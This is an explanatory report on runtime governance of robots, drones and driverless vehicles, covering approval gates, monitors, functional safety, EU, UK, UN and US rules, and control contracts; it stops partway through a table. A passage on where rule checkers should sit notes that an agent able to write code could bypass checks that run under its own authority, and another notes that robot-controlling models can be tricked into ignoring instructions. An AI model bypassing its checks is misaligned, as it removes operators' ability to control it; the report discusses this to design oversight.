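# Runtime governance of robots and other autonomous physical systems

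## What runtime governance means and how it differs from policy

Runtime governance is an organisation's control over an autonomous machine while the machine is working. It includes deciding which actions may start, watching them, stepping in when something goes wrong, and keeping a record. Policy-level governance, which is older and more familiar, consists of the laws, technical standards and company rules that set duties and limits and assign responsibility for them. People mostly revise these rules at intervals of months or years, but a robot arm can break one in a fraction of a second. Much of the subject therefore concerns how to apply the rules at the speed the machine acts.

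Autonomous physical systems are robots, drones, driverless vehicles and similar machines that sense their surroundings, decide what to do and act without a person commanding each step. The nearest official term is "robot", which the International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. Autonomy there means performing intended tasks from the current state and sensor readings, without human intervention. A cart that follows a painted line and stops for obstacles has some autonomy, but less than a machine that works out how to grip an unfamiliar parcel.

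ISO defines an "operator" as a person who starts, monitors and stops a robot. This report instead uses "operator" for the organisation that runs the machines, and "supervisor" for a person who watches, assists or overrides them.

### From fixed programs to learned controllers

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, divide the history of robots into three generations. From the 1950s to the 1970s, robots replayed fixed motions without sensory feedback. From the 1970s to the 2000s, engineers added vision, force and touch sensors, but the robots still followed if-then rules. Since the 2010s, robots have begun to plan, learn from experience and cope with situations outside their original programming. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, and most deployed robots are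 still single-purpose machines that repeat a task such as spray-painting cars.

The difference matters for governance because an engineer can read a fixed program. If it tells the arm to go to a certain point, close the gripper and lift 30 centimetres, the engineer knows in advance what the arm will do, and an inspector can approve those exact movements. A learned controller is a trained model that turns sensor data into movements that nobody wrote down. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a common method, which starts with a model trained on images and text and trains it further to output robot actions. The paper's final entry in a contest of simulated household chores also used an agent for 14 tasks. The agent was built on GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that could solve some chores the learned controller could not.

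Whatever model it uses, a robot runs in a loop, which *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes. Sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings, a model selects an action, controllers compute the commands, and motors carry them out. New sensor readings then show what happened, which may differ from what the model predicted. For example, a gripper can close without holding the cup.

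The parts of this loop run at very different rates. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, report that learned controllers typically issue target positions 5 to 50 times a second, while fixed servo loops beneath them convert each target into motor torque at up to 1,000 times a second. A large model needs 50 to 300 milliseconds for each pass, so it often outputs a "chunk" of half a second to two seconds of movement. New camera images do not change a chunk while the robot is carrying it out. Only the servo loops respond to a disturbance during that time, and because they cannot distinguish intended contact from an obstacle, they push harder until something yields or a limit trips. A gripper moving at half a metre a second travels between 25 centimetres and a metre during a chunk, far enough to hit a person's hand that enters its path.

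### Two meanings of "policy"

Robotics papers call the learned controller a "policy". The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) gives the usual meaning, a model that maps current observations to future actions. To a lawyer or a safety manager, a policy is a written rule. Both senses can appear in one paper. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), for example, refers to "policy learning" for robots and also to "policy-constrained execution", where the policy is the rulebook that constrains execution. From here on, this report uses "policy" for written rules and "learned controller" for the trained model.

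### A warehouse with 1,000 robots

An operator might run 1,000 mobile robots in a single warehouse. Each robot has an arm, and a learned controller moves it. The robots drive between shelves, pick up items and boxes, and bring them to workstations. People work in the same aisles, packing, restocking and repairing.

The number of robots is realistic. Amazon describes a single facility where thousands of mobile robots and a suite of robotic arms bring items to employees. Putting an arm on every robot is somewhat ahead of current practice. According to the trade outlet BTW Media, most of Amazon's million robots move shelves, pods or packages, and picking single items still depends on filters, retries and handoffs to people. In one trial of a picking robot, 90.9% of attempts to extract an item succeeded, but only 4,690 of the 6,561 requests assigned to the robot (about 71.5%) ended in a successful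 extraction, because the rest were deferred at the planning stage or failed in other ways. If the warehouse robots did no better, people would have to step in throughout the day.

Even a small error rate also produces many mistakes across a fleet. Rachman and colleagues point out that a machine which acts as intended 99% of the time, and makes 10,000 movements a day, makes 100 mistakes a day. If all 1,000 robots in the warehouse had that workload and error rate, they would make 10 million movements and 100,000 mistakes a day. Most would be trivial, such as a missed grip or a crooked parcel. If only one mistake in 10,000 endangered somebody, there would still be ten dangerous mistakes a day. At 99.99% reliability, with the same share of dangerous mistakes, there would be one every ten days. These estimates depend heavily on that share, which is invented, and a real operator would have to measure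 it. But the volume alone rules out human review of each movement, since 10 million a day is about 116 every second.

### The two layers side by side

A company might have a rule that no robot may lift a load above shoulder height while a person is within two metres. Writing the rule, choosing the two-metre limit and naming the manager who may change it are policy-level governance. At runtime, the system must estimate the distance to the nearest person, compare it with the limit and hold back the lift if the person is too close. An approval gate does this before the lift starts. It is software that allows, modifies, refuses or escalates a proposed action before it reaches the motors. A runtime monitor keeps checking during the lift because the person may walk closer.

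Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a company preprint, distinguish certifying a system, which establishes that it met its requirements on some past date, from checking during operation that it is still within the limits of that certificate. A warehouse's layout, crowding and mix of tasks change, so its robots can end up outside those limits even if nobody has touched them. When the surroundings have changed that much, Eide and Holt want the operator to recertify the system or redraw the conditions it may work in, which returns the problem to the policy level.

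Qin and colleagues express the link from policy down to runtime rules as a formula, Π = Π(E, O, H). The rules in force at a given moment, Π, depend on the environment E (a simulator, an empty hall, a hall with people in it), the organisation's policy O, and the arrangement of human authority H, such as who must approve what. Company policy is therefore an input to runtime governance. Because the rules also depend on the environment, the same robot with the same learned controller can work under loose rules in a fenced test area and strict ones in a shared aisle.

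| | Policy-level governance | Runtime governance |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Legislators, standards committees, the operator's managers | Approval gates and runtime monitors; supervisors and workers on the floor |
| How fast | Months to years, sooner after a serious accident | Milliseconds for a software check, seconds to minutes for a person |
| On what evidence | Risk assessments, test results, audits, incident reports | Live sensor readings, the proposed action, the machine's condition, the rules in force |
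| What failure looks like | A missing or outdated rule; a duty that nobody holds | A refusal that comes too late; a person the sensors miss; an alarm that nobody has the power to act on |
| Who answers for it | The body that issued the rule; within the company, its executives | The operator first, then any supplier whose component failed |

The bottom row is the least settled. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots that run on large pretrained models, argues that accountability should be shared among model providers, manufacturers, integrators, cloud services and deployers, rather than placed entirely on the final deployer. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI*, a commentary, also supports spreading duties across the suppliers, through agreements on matters such as evidence retention, update notices and the authority to suspend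 operation. But it says there must be one clear point of responsibility for the finished system, and that the deploying organisation should understand the product well enough to judge the risk. The two positions are compatible if the warehouse operator is held responsible first and has contracts that let it make claims against its suppliers. Without such contracts, the operator may be unable to get the records it needs to find out what happened.

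### Three definitions that do not quite agree

Qin and colleagues give the most exact published definition, in a research paper that tests its design in simulation. A system has policy-constrained execution if every action the agent initiates is checked against an explicit set of rules before it goes ahead, and can then be observed, interrupted and intervened in until it ends. This excludes machines that act without a check and machines whose actions pass one check beforehand and then run unwatched. The agent only proposes actions, and a separate layer determines which of them may run now.

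The World Economic Forum published *Why governance is the new infrastructure for physical AI*, a commentary by Ariki Ono, the founder of a Japanese company. It describes a pyramid with three tiers of people. Executives set the purpose and the appetite for risk, and specify which decisions no algorithm may make. System designers turn this into stop rules, safe states, monitoring and points where a human must give approval. Frontline workers have the authority to override the machine, with escalation paths that do not penalise them for using it.

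The third account, Mavračić's *Governing AI that actually listens*, is an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Mavračić objects that AI inventories, risk registers, checklists and dashboards stop at the organisation and never reach the AI system. He wants a rule layer that "travels with the deployed agent" and allows, blocks or escalates each decision as the agent makes it. An insulin device, for example, would hold back a risky dose at 2 a.m. and alert a clinician. Both commentaries argue for what should be built, and neither reports a test of its proposal.

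Suppose a warehouse robot has begun to lift a box and a worker steps into the aisle. Under the definition in Qin and colleagues, a monitor must be able to detect and interrupt the lift. A fully automatic system would satisfy that definition, although the paper's own design includes a human override. For Ono, the worker must be able to stop the robot without getting into trouble over lost output. A warehouse with good stop buttons and decent managers could meet that demand without checking any of the robot's individual actions.

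Mavračić is also right that if the rules are stored on a central server, the robot in the aisle has none when the wireless link drops. But the same article proposes enforcement inside the agent, which conflicts with the research. Qin and colleagues put the rules outside the agent so that the operator can inspect, test and change them without touching the model. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, reaches a similar view about software agents. It classes checks that run under an agent's own authority as self-regulation. Nobody can audit or update such checks independently, and an agent that writes code could write code to bypass them.

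Most of this disagreement goes away once we distinguish where a rule checker runs from what authority it has. The checker can run on the robot's own computer and still be separate from the learned controller. The operator then gets fast decisions even when the connection is lost, and rules it can read and edit. Outside enforcement is still needed, contrary to Mavračić's hope that systems which "genuinely understand" their boundaries will make it unnecessary. Good training may well reduce the number of bad proposals, but an operator cannot inspect a system's understanding as it would a rule file. Separation can also fail, as Stanford Law School's pallet example illustrates. If the learned controller and the safety layer rely on the same blocked camera view, the safety layer may confirm the controller's mistake.

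Kaptein and colleagues make two points that also apply to robots. First, governance can call for human approval, but the hard part is deciding when to call for it and what to show the reviewer. Second, some violations exist only in a sequence of actions. Their examples involve data: reading a confidential file and sending an email are each fine, but sending the email after reading the file may be a leak. In the warehouse, a robot is allowed to raise a heavy box and to turn sharply, but doing both at once could tip it over.

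A fourth formulation, the benchmark *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), covers a gap in the others. It tests whether a deployed system stays within its rules, can recover, leaves an auditable trail, accepts human override and remains safe as it is updated. The last property matters because checking one action at a time reveals little about a software release that changes the behaviour of all 1,000 robots overnight.

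A workable definition of runtime governance, drawing on each of these, is the set of checks, monitoring, interventions and records that apply policy-level rules while the machine operates. It must continue throughout the action, as in the research definition, and named people must have a right to intervene that they can use in practice, as Ono demands. Engineers can choose where the software sits.

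### Functional safety, monitoring and motion control

Engineers were keeping machines from hurting people long before anyone used the phrase "runtime governance", and much of that work is called functional safety. IEC (2022), the standards body for electrical equipment, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and functional safety as the part of it that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. Omron's *What Is Functional Safety?* gives the example of a heat sensor that cuts the power before a motor overheats. Heat-resistant insulation may protect against the same hazard, but it does not count as functional safety. Engineers aim to make the cut-off very unlikely to fail when someone needs it.

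Runtime governance relies on conventional safety devices. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) explicitly covers conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. A laser scanner that stops a robot when something comes too close would be an example. But the scanner has no information about whether the robot is authorised to be in that aisle or to open that box, so it would not stop a robot from carrying out a forbidden job that endangers no one.

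Hazards can also arise when no component has failed. For cars, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that ISO 26262 deals with failures caused by faults, while ISO 21448 deals with foreseeable misuse and with functions that are inadequate for the situation. A learned controller that mistakes a crouching worker for a carton belongs in the second category, because it endangers the worker even though no component is faulty.

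Monitoring alone is also insufficient. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) draws on earlier research to distinguish runtime enforcement, which blocks, edits or replays unsafe actions, from runtime verification, which detects violations after the fact. If a red light comes on in a control room but nobody has the authority or the means to stop the robot, the control room has verification without enforcement and can only record the accident.

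Ordinary motion control makes a robot arm reach its target accurately, but doesn't determine whether anyone should have set that target. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a research survey, distinguishes reliability, physical controllability and governability. Reliability is correct service over time. Physical controllability is the ability to keep the machine in acceptable states, or return it to them, with the sensing and motor power available. Governability means that authorised people or supervisory mechanisms can observe, constrain, interrupt, degrade, recover or transfer what the machine is doing. A robot can be reliable and controllable but still ungovernable if neither people nor supervisory mechanisms can interrupt it while it is running.

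### Why physical action raises the stakes

Some governance requirements for office software apply to robots unchanged. Yang and colleagues give the example of limits on how much data a vehicle logs. Other requirements have the same name but cover different issues. For robots, accountability includes determining who is liable for an injury. Still others, such as functional safety certification, have no counterpart in purely digital AI.

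An action that was permissible when it began can become impermissible before it finishes, as when a worker steps into the aisle. The check itself also takes time. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, observes that a correct block is not enough if it arrives after the machine has physically committed to the action. A robot driving at 1.5 metres a second travels 45 centimetres during a 300-millisecond check, before its brakes begin to work.

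Many physical effects are also permanent. An office program can often restore yesterday's version of a file, but Qin and colleagues point out that software alone cannot undo a physical change. If a robot has put a box in the wrong place, it has to go and fetch it, and if it has dropped a jar, it cannot return to the earlier state. Gao and colleagues note that a failure can also leave a robot in a position from which it cannot continue its original plan, so it needs a recovery routine or help from a person.

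Pausing isn't always safe either. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, stopping at once can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in contact with something. Moving away can be worse. Yang and colleagues recount how a driverless taxi in San Francisco misclassified its situation and began to pull over, as a careful driver would in most emergencies, when it should have stayed where it was. It dragged a pedestrian across the street. This is why Eide and Holt treat withdrawing a machine's authority to act and physically stopping it as separate steps. For example, a warehouse robot that loses its permission to act while holding a heavy box above a worker still has to put the box down safely.

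## What laws, standards and company policies require during operation

As of December 2026, a robot operator in the European Union has few AI-specific legal duties while the machines are working. Lawmakers have written many such duties, but in July 2026 they postponed most of them to December 2027 or August 2028 and moved machinery out of the main regime. Until then, the operator has to rely on general machine-safety and workplace-safety law, voluntary standards and its own rules. Rules for road vehicles are further along because driverless cars already share streets with members of the public who have not agreed to work beside them.

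### Voluntary management frameworks

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI. Outside auditors can certify a company against it. The company must decide what to monitor, how and when, and keep evidence of the results. The standard's list of controls also includes monitoring systems in operation and recording event logs. But it doesn't set how close a warehouse robot may come to a person, or how quickly a supervisor must respond to an alarm. A company that planned to review near misses once a quarter, and did so, might well pass its audit.

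The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023, is also voluntary and offers no certification. It deals more directly with the running system by recommending that organisations have working mechanisms, with named people responsible for them, to override, disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. The framework also lists real-time monitoring and response times among the things safety metrics should reflect, but leaves organisations to set the values.

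Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, covers AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks using other software. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and permissions in advance, requiring human approval at checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions, and monitoring the agent after deployment. Most of this concerns office software, but the advice would also apply to an agent whose tools are machines, such as one that dispatches warehouse robots. Human approval would suit an order to send 40 robots into a crowded aisle, but not each robot's individual movements.

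### The EU AI Act's duties

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III or because it is part of a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A warehouse operator is normally a deployer.

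*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". For a robot holding a load, that may rule out cutting the power. The article requires oversight to be effective and in proportion to the risk, but it sets no maximum time for reaching the safe state and no limit on how many machines one person may watch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines the difficulty of checking compliance with these general requirements, some of which concern a person's state of mind, such as remaining aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a system's output too much).

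The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The deployer must monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think that following the instructions could create a risk of the kind the Act defines. An employer must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work. Automatically generated logs must be kept for at least six months, but this duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, so logs in the manufacturer's cloud may fall outside it.

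Serious incidents have firmer deadlines. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to notify the national market surveillance authority as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days of the date when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. During its investigation, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause until it has informed the authorities. For example, a manufacturer would have to notify them before retraining the controller to see whether the fault went away.

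The deployer must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty. The provider counts as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidance by the law firm Freshfields. A warehouse therefore needs someone who can prepare a report to the authorities, even if the contract gives that job to the manufacturer.

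The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as one aim of the reporting duty. But the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to (definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*), so near misses don't count. If workers in the example warehouse jumped clear of every dangerous mistake, the provider would have nothing to report under this article. Stanford Law School argues that near misses matter as much as completed incidents because they reveal a hazard before anyone is hurt. An operator that agrees will have to record near misses under its own rules.

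### The postponement, and the removal of machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and set 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Article 26 follows these dates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk start later, so it appears to have little to apply to for now.

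The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management systems, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. In the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems, and thinks the changes are largely cosmetic and only give Brussels more time.

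The Omnibus changed which rules apply to robots, and this matters more than its change of date. It moved machinery into a part of Annex I where only a few of the AI Act's provisions apply directly, and Articles 14, 26, 72 and 73 are not among them. Instead, the Commission must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including human oversight, and its articles on quality management, providers' logs, post-market monitoring and incident reporting.

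Article 26 is not on that list, so for AI in machinery, nothing guarantees that new rules will replace the deployer's duties to appoint competent supervisors, suspend use when a risk appears and inform workers. Employers must still follow general workplace-safety law. The AI Act also lets member states keep or introduce rules more favourable to workers, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But an operator with warehouses in several countries may then have different duties in each.

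In a warehouse, software that assigns tasks to human packers based on their individual behaviour, or evaluates their performance, is an Annex III use, so its deployer will have to meet Article 26 in full from December 2027. Article 26 will not apply to the robot arm working next to those packers, even though the arm could injure them.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object to this arrangement on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Until the delegated acts are in place, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani argue that a standard cannot create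 a protection the law does not guarantee. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* is less critical. The stated aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing any, but the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

### Machinery law and the robot standard

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. A published correction moved the date from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy. The regulation mainly binds manufacturers, and machines already on the market stay under the old directive. But an operator can take on the manufacturer's duties by substantially modifying a machine in a way that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The modification can be digital, so a warehouse that plans to retrain its robots' learned controllers should check first whether doing so would give it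 those duties.

The regulation includes several requirements for machines that act autonomously or change their own behaviour. Ståhl and Romani write that it contains no AI-specific obligations equivalent to the AI Act's, which is fair for data governance and bias. But under the regulation, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must also be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its safety software, and that data must remain available for a year. These records would partly fill the gap in the forklift story, but they are for answering requests from national authorities, and drivers and safety representatives get no right to see them.

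The regulation also requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information remotely, stop or restart the machine, or send it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active. This is one of the clearest runtime rules in European law, since an inspector can switch the function off and see whether the robot moves. But the regulation does not require continuous supervision or limit how many robots one person may supervise.

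ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, supplies more of the engineering detail. Part 1 of the 2025 revision is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the integrators who install robots in a working system. The revision absorbed an earlier technical specification on people and robots sharing a space. It treats collaboration as a property of the whole application, since an arm that is safe when it carries a sponge may be dangerous when it carries a knife. The standard includes ways to limit contact force and to slow or stop a robot as a person approaches, with a formula for the separation distance. The driving base of a warehouse robot falls under other standards, such as ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks. These standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. They also depend on the integrator knowing what the robot will do, which is harder when a learned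 controller picks up new tasks.

### Rules for driverless vehicles

Vehicle regulators have been more willing to write numbers into their rules. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the system must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting a manoeuvre to stop the car safely. The UN's broader regulation on automated driving systems, which a working party finished drafting in January 2026, relies more on process. It requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring and reporting once it is on the road. UN vehicle regulations bind only the countries that apply them, so an operator has to check which rules apply in each country where it drives.

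Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company is responsible for each authorised vehicle and must keep it up to that standard in use. Journeys without a responsible person on board need a licensed operator. Inspectors will be able to investigate incidents without having to assign blame. The Act leaves most operational detail to secondary legislation, and the government has aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

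Since July 2026, emergency officials in California have been able to send a manufacturer an electronic message marking out an area, and the manufacturer must direct its driverless vehicles to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. The state can also suspend a company's permit, as it did with Cruise after the San Francisco crash.

The US road-safety agency NHTSA first issued its federal crash-reporting order in 2021. As amended in June 2025, the order gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes, including fatal ones. It covers crashes in which the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so handing back control just before impact doesn't exempt a company from reporting. Warehouse robots have no equivalent federal order, but US employers must report any work-related death to the workplace-safety agency OSHA within eight hours, and a worker's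 amputation or hospital admission within 24 hours. These deadlines are much tighter than the AI Act's, and they apply whatever type of machine is involved.

### The duties side by side

| Instrument | Who is bound | Duty during operation | Deadline or threshold | What is left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | Monitor AI systems and keep evidence | Set by the organisation | What to measure and what counts as acceptable |
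| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody; voluntary | Be able to override or deactivate a system | None | Response times, who decides |
| Singapore's agent framework | Nobody; voluntary | Limit permissions, approve risky actions, monitor | None | Which actions need approval |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers | Make oversight and a safe halt possible | No time limit | Time to halt, machines per supervisor |
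| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers | Supervise, monitor, suspend use, keep logs | Logs for at least six months | How closely to monitor; AI in machinery not covered |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers | Collect and analyse performance data | None | Which data, how often |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers, sometimes deployers | Report serious incidents | 15, 10 or 2 days | Near misses |
| Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Mainly manufacturers | Supervisory function, movement limits, safety records | No operation without an active supervisory function; some data for one year | Robots per supervisor; AI requirements due by August 2028 |
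| ISO 10218 (2025) | Manufacturers and integrators who adopt it | Limit force, speed and distance near people | Formulas and limit values | Tasks the integrator did not foresee |
| UN Regulation 157 | Vehicle manufacturers, where applied | Hand over to the driver or stop safely | At least 10 seconds to respond | Driving without a driver |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Authorised companies and licensed operators | Stay as safe as a careful, competent driver | Set by outcome | Detail in later regulations |
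| California's emergency-area rule | Manufacturers of driverless vehicles | Direct vehicles out of a marked area | Two minutes | How the vehicles get out |
| US federal crash-reporting order | Manufacturers and operators named in it | Report crashes | Five days for the most serious | How to prevent them |

The AI Act rows use the dates from the Omnibus. Several vehicle rules are still changing, so an operator should check the current text before relying on a deadline.

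### A rule with a stopwatch and a rule with a file

California's emergency-area rule is an example of a measurable runtime duty. A company must instruct its fleet within two minutes of an emergency message, and time stamps on both show whether it did. A late instruction breaks the rule, however good the company's procedures are. The company may use remote staff or software to comply, and may choose any route out of the area.

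Article 72 of the AI Act imposes a process duty on providers, who must "establish and document a post-market monitoring system" in proportion to the technology and its risks, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*. The system must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the product's life. But the article does not specify what to measure, how often, or what result should make the provider act. A robot manufacturer could review a monthly report on dropped parcels and never check how close its robots come to people. An inspector might call that disproportionate to the risk but would have to argue the point, whereas an inspector applying the California rule only has to calculate the time between two events.

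The Omnibus has further loosened Article 72. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a harmonised template for the monitoring plan. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template instead, so that providers can fit monitoring to their own organisation.

### Should the law fix the numbers?

There is a good argument for flexibility. Stanford Law School points out that a warehouse arm, a surgical robot and a driverless car do not need identical controls merely because they run on the same kind of model. A one-second stopping limit might be too long for an arm beside a packer and far too short for a truck at motorway speed. Detailed rules also become outdated. In the trade column *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, Hsu (2026) observes that existing robot safety frameworks were designed for deterministic machines in controlled environments.

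Much AI governance relies on testing a model before its release. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that other measures are also needed, including monitoring after deployment, because a model's abilities can grow after release. This can happen when somebody gives the model more computing time, better tools or a robot body, and future models may keep learning while in use. Once a model controls a robot, a weakness such as being easy to trick into ignoring its instructions becomes a physical danger. This reasoning supports runtime duties, but it also suggests that legislators who fixed the details of those duties today would have to guess what machines will be able to do in 2030.

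A company can meet process duties on paper but not in practice. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, describes how this happens without anyone intending to cheat. Authority exists in several places, including the written procedure, the software permissions and what people actually do, and different teams maintain each of them. In the warehouse, the procedure might name the night-shift lead as the person who can stop the whole fleet, while the control software grants that permission only to day managers. An auditor who reads only the procedure will approve it. Shariff proposes scoring the gap between documented and practised authority, partly by comparing the documents with logs of real decisions. The method is still untested, but an auditor can do a basic check without it by asking the night-shift lead to stop the fleet and seeing whether it stops.

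Stanford Law School likewise argues that a nominal supervisor offers little protection if intervention is impossible in practice. Article 26 requires supervisors to have competence, training, authority and support, but one person watching 200 robots could have all four and still intervene too late.

Both sides are right about different kinds of number. The law can safely fix limits that depend on the human body, such as the force a hand can bear, because they hardly change. It can also fix reporting deadlines and periods for keeping logs, which don't depend on how the robot works. Stopping times, sensor ranges and the number of robots per supervisor depend on the technology and the site, so the law could require the operator to choose a figure, justify it and pass tests against it. For instance, a warehouse would declare that any robot reaches a safe state within 1.5 seconds of a stop command,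 and an inspector could check this with a stopwatch.

None of the general AI frameworks above requires this of a warehouse operator, so for now it has to come from company policy. A useful policy would state how long a stop may take, how many robots one person may supervise, who may restart a robot after a stop, which near misses staff must report, and how long the company keeps its logs. A company that sets its own limits may choose lenient ones. Publishing them would help, because a labour inspector who saw a stopping limit of 1.5 seconds at one warehouse and six seconds at another with the same robots would know to visit the second one first.

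## Turning written rules into limits a machine can check

A company that sets its own limits has to express them as something a machine can measure. A staff handbook can include the rule "Robots must give way to people", but no program can test it because it doesn't specify how close is too close or what giving way consists of. Yang and colleagues suggest measuring the share of governance requirements that have a runnable test. A rule that robots must yield to pedestrians would count as testable only after someone restated it as a distance to keep.

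The share of rules that have tests quickly shows how much of a rulebook depends on people noticing violations. If a warehouse has 40 rules for its robots and tests for 12 of them, supervisors and workers have to check compliance with the other 28 themselves. A company could inflate this share by writing trivial tests or deleting its vaguer rules.

### The control contract

Yang and colleagues propose a record for each requirement, called a control contract, with six fields: owner, artifact, metric, threshold, evidence and trigger.

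Yang and colleagues want each safety-critical decision to have exactly one accountable owner, who has the authority to make it. Several people may do the work, but if two are accountable, each can assume that the other has dealt with the decision.

The artifact is a versioned item that puts the requirement into effect. In the warehouse, it should be the settings file on the robots, since the distance in the handbook may differ from the one the robots use. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 requires checksums for safety settings and protection against unauthorised changes. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file, so the operator can check automatically whether all 1,000 robots hold the approved version.

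The metric is the quantity to measure. "Distance to a person" is too loose, because one engineer could measure from the centre of the robot's base and another from the tip of its gripper, and their results could differ by a metre. "Person" also needs a definition. In *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021) note that the usual sensors can hardly tell people from vehicles, so a robot slows or stops for a passing cart as it would for a worker. They tested thermal cameras, which detected a person up to four metres away, and proposed letting robots keep a shorter distance from machines than from people. That could prevent many needless stops in a building with 1,000 robots. But clothing hides body heat, so the safer definition counts every object as a person unless the system has positively identified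 it as a machine.

The threshold is the acceptable value, and the owner has to declare it before the tests, because engineers who choose it afterwards will be tempted to choose one that the robot meets.

The evidence is the test record for the exact configuration in use. Yang and colleagues give the rule of thumb that if a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. So 300 trials without a failure support a rate below about 1%. Trials on the same afternoon provide less evidence because they share the same floor, lighting and calibration. In one of their examples, 300 trials spread over 15 sessions count as only about 103 independent ones, which raises the bound to nearly 3%. If each of the 1,000 warehouse robots stopped for people 50 times a day, even a 1% failure rate would mean 500 failed stops daily. Showing that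 the rate is low enough through stopping trials alone would take an impractical number of trials, so the operator also needs an engineering analysis of the brakes and sensors.

The trigger states what makes the evidence expire. A contract for the warehouse might look like this, with invented entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The site safety manager, or one named deputy on each other shift |
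| Artifact | Separation settings, version 7, on every robot |
| Metric | Distance from the outermost point of the robot and its load to the nearest object not identified as a machine |
| Threshold | The robot stops if the distance falls below 1.4 metres; top speed 1.0 metre a second |
| Evidence | Stopping tests with full loads, with the date, floor condition and software versions |
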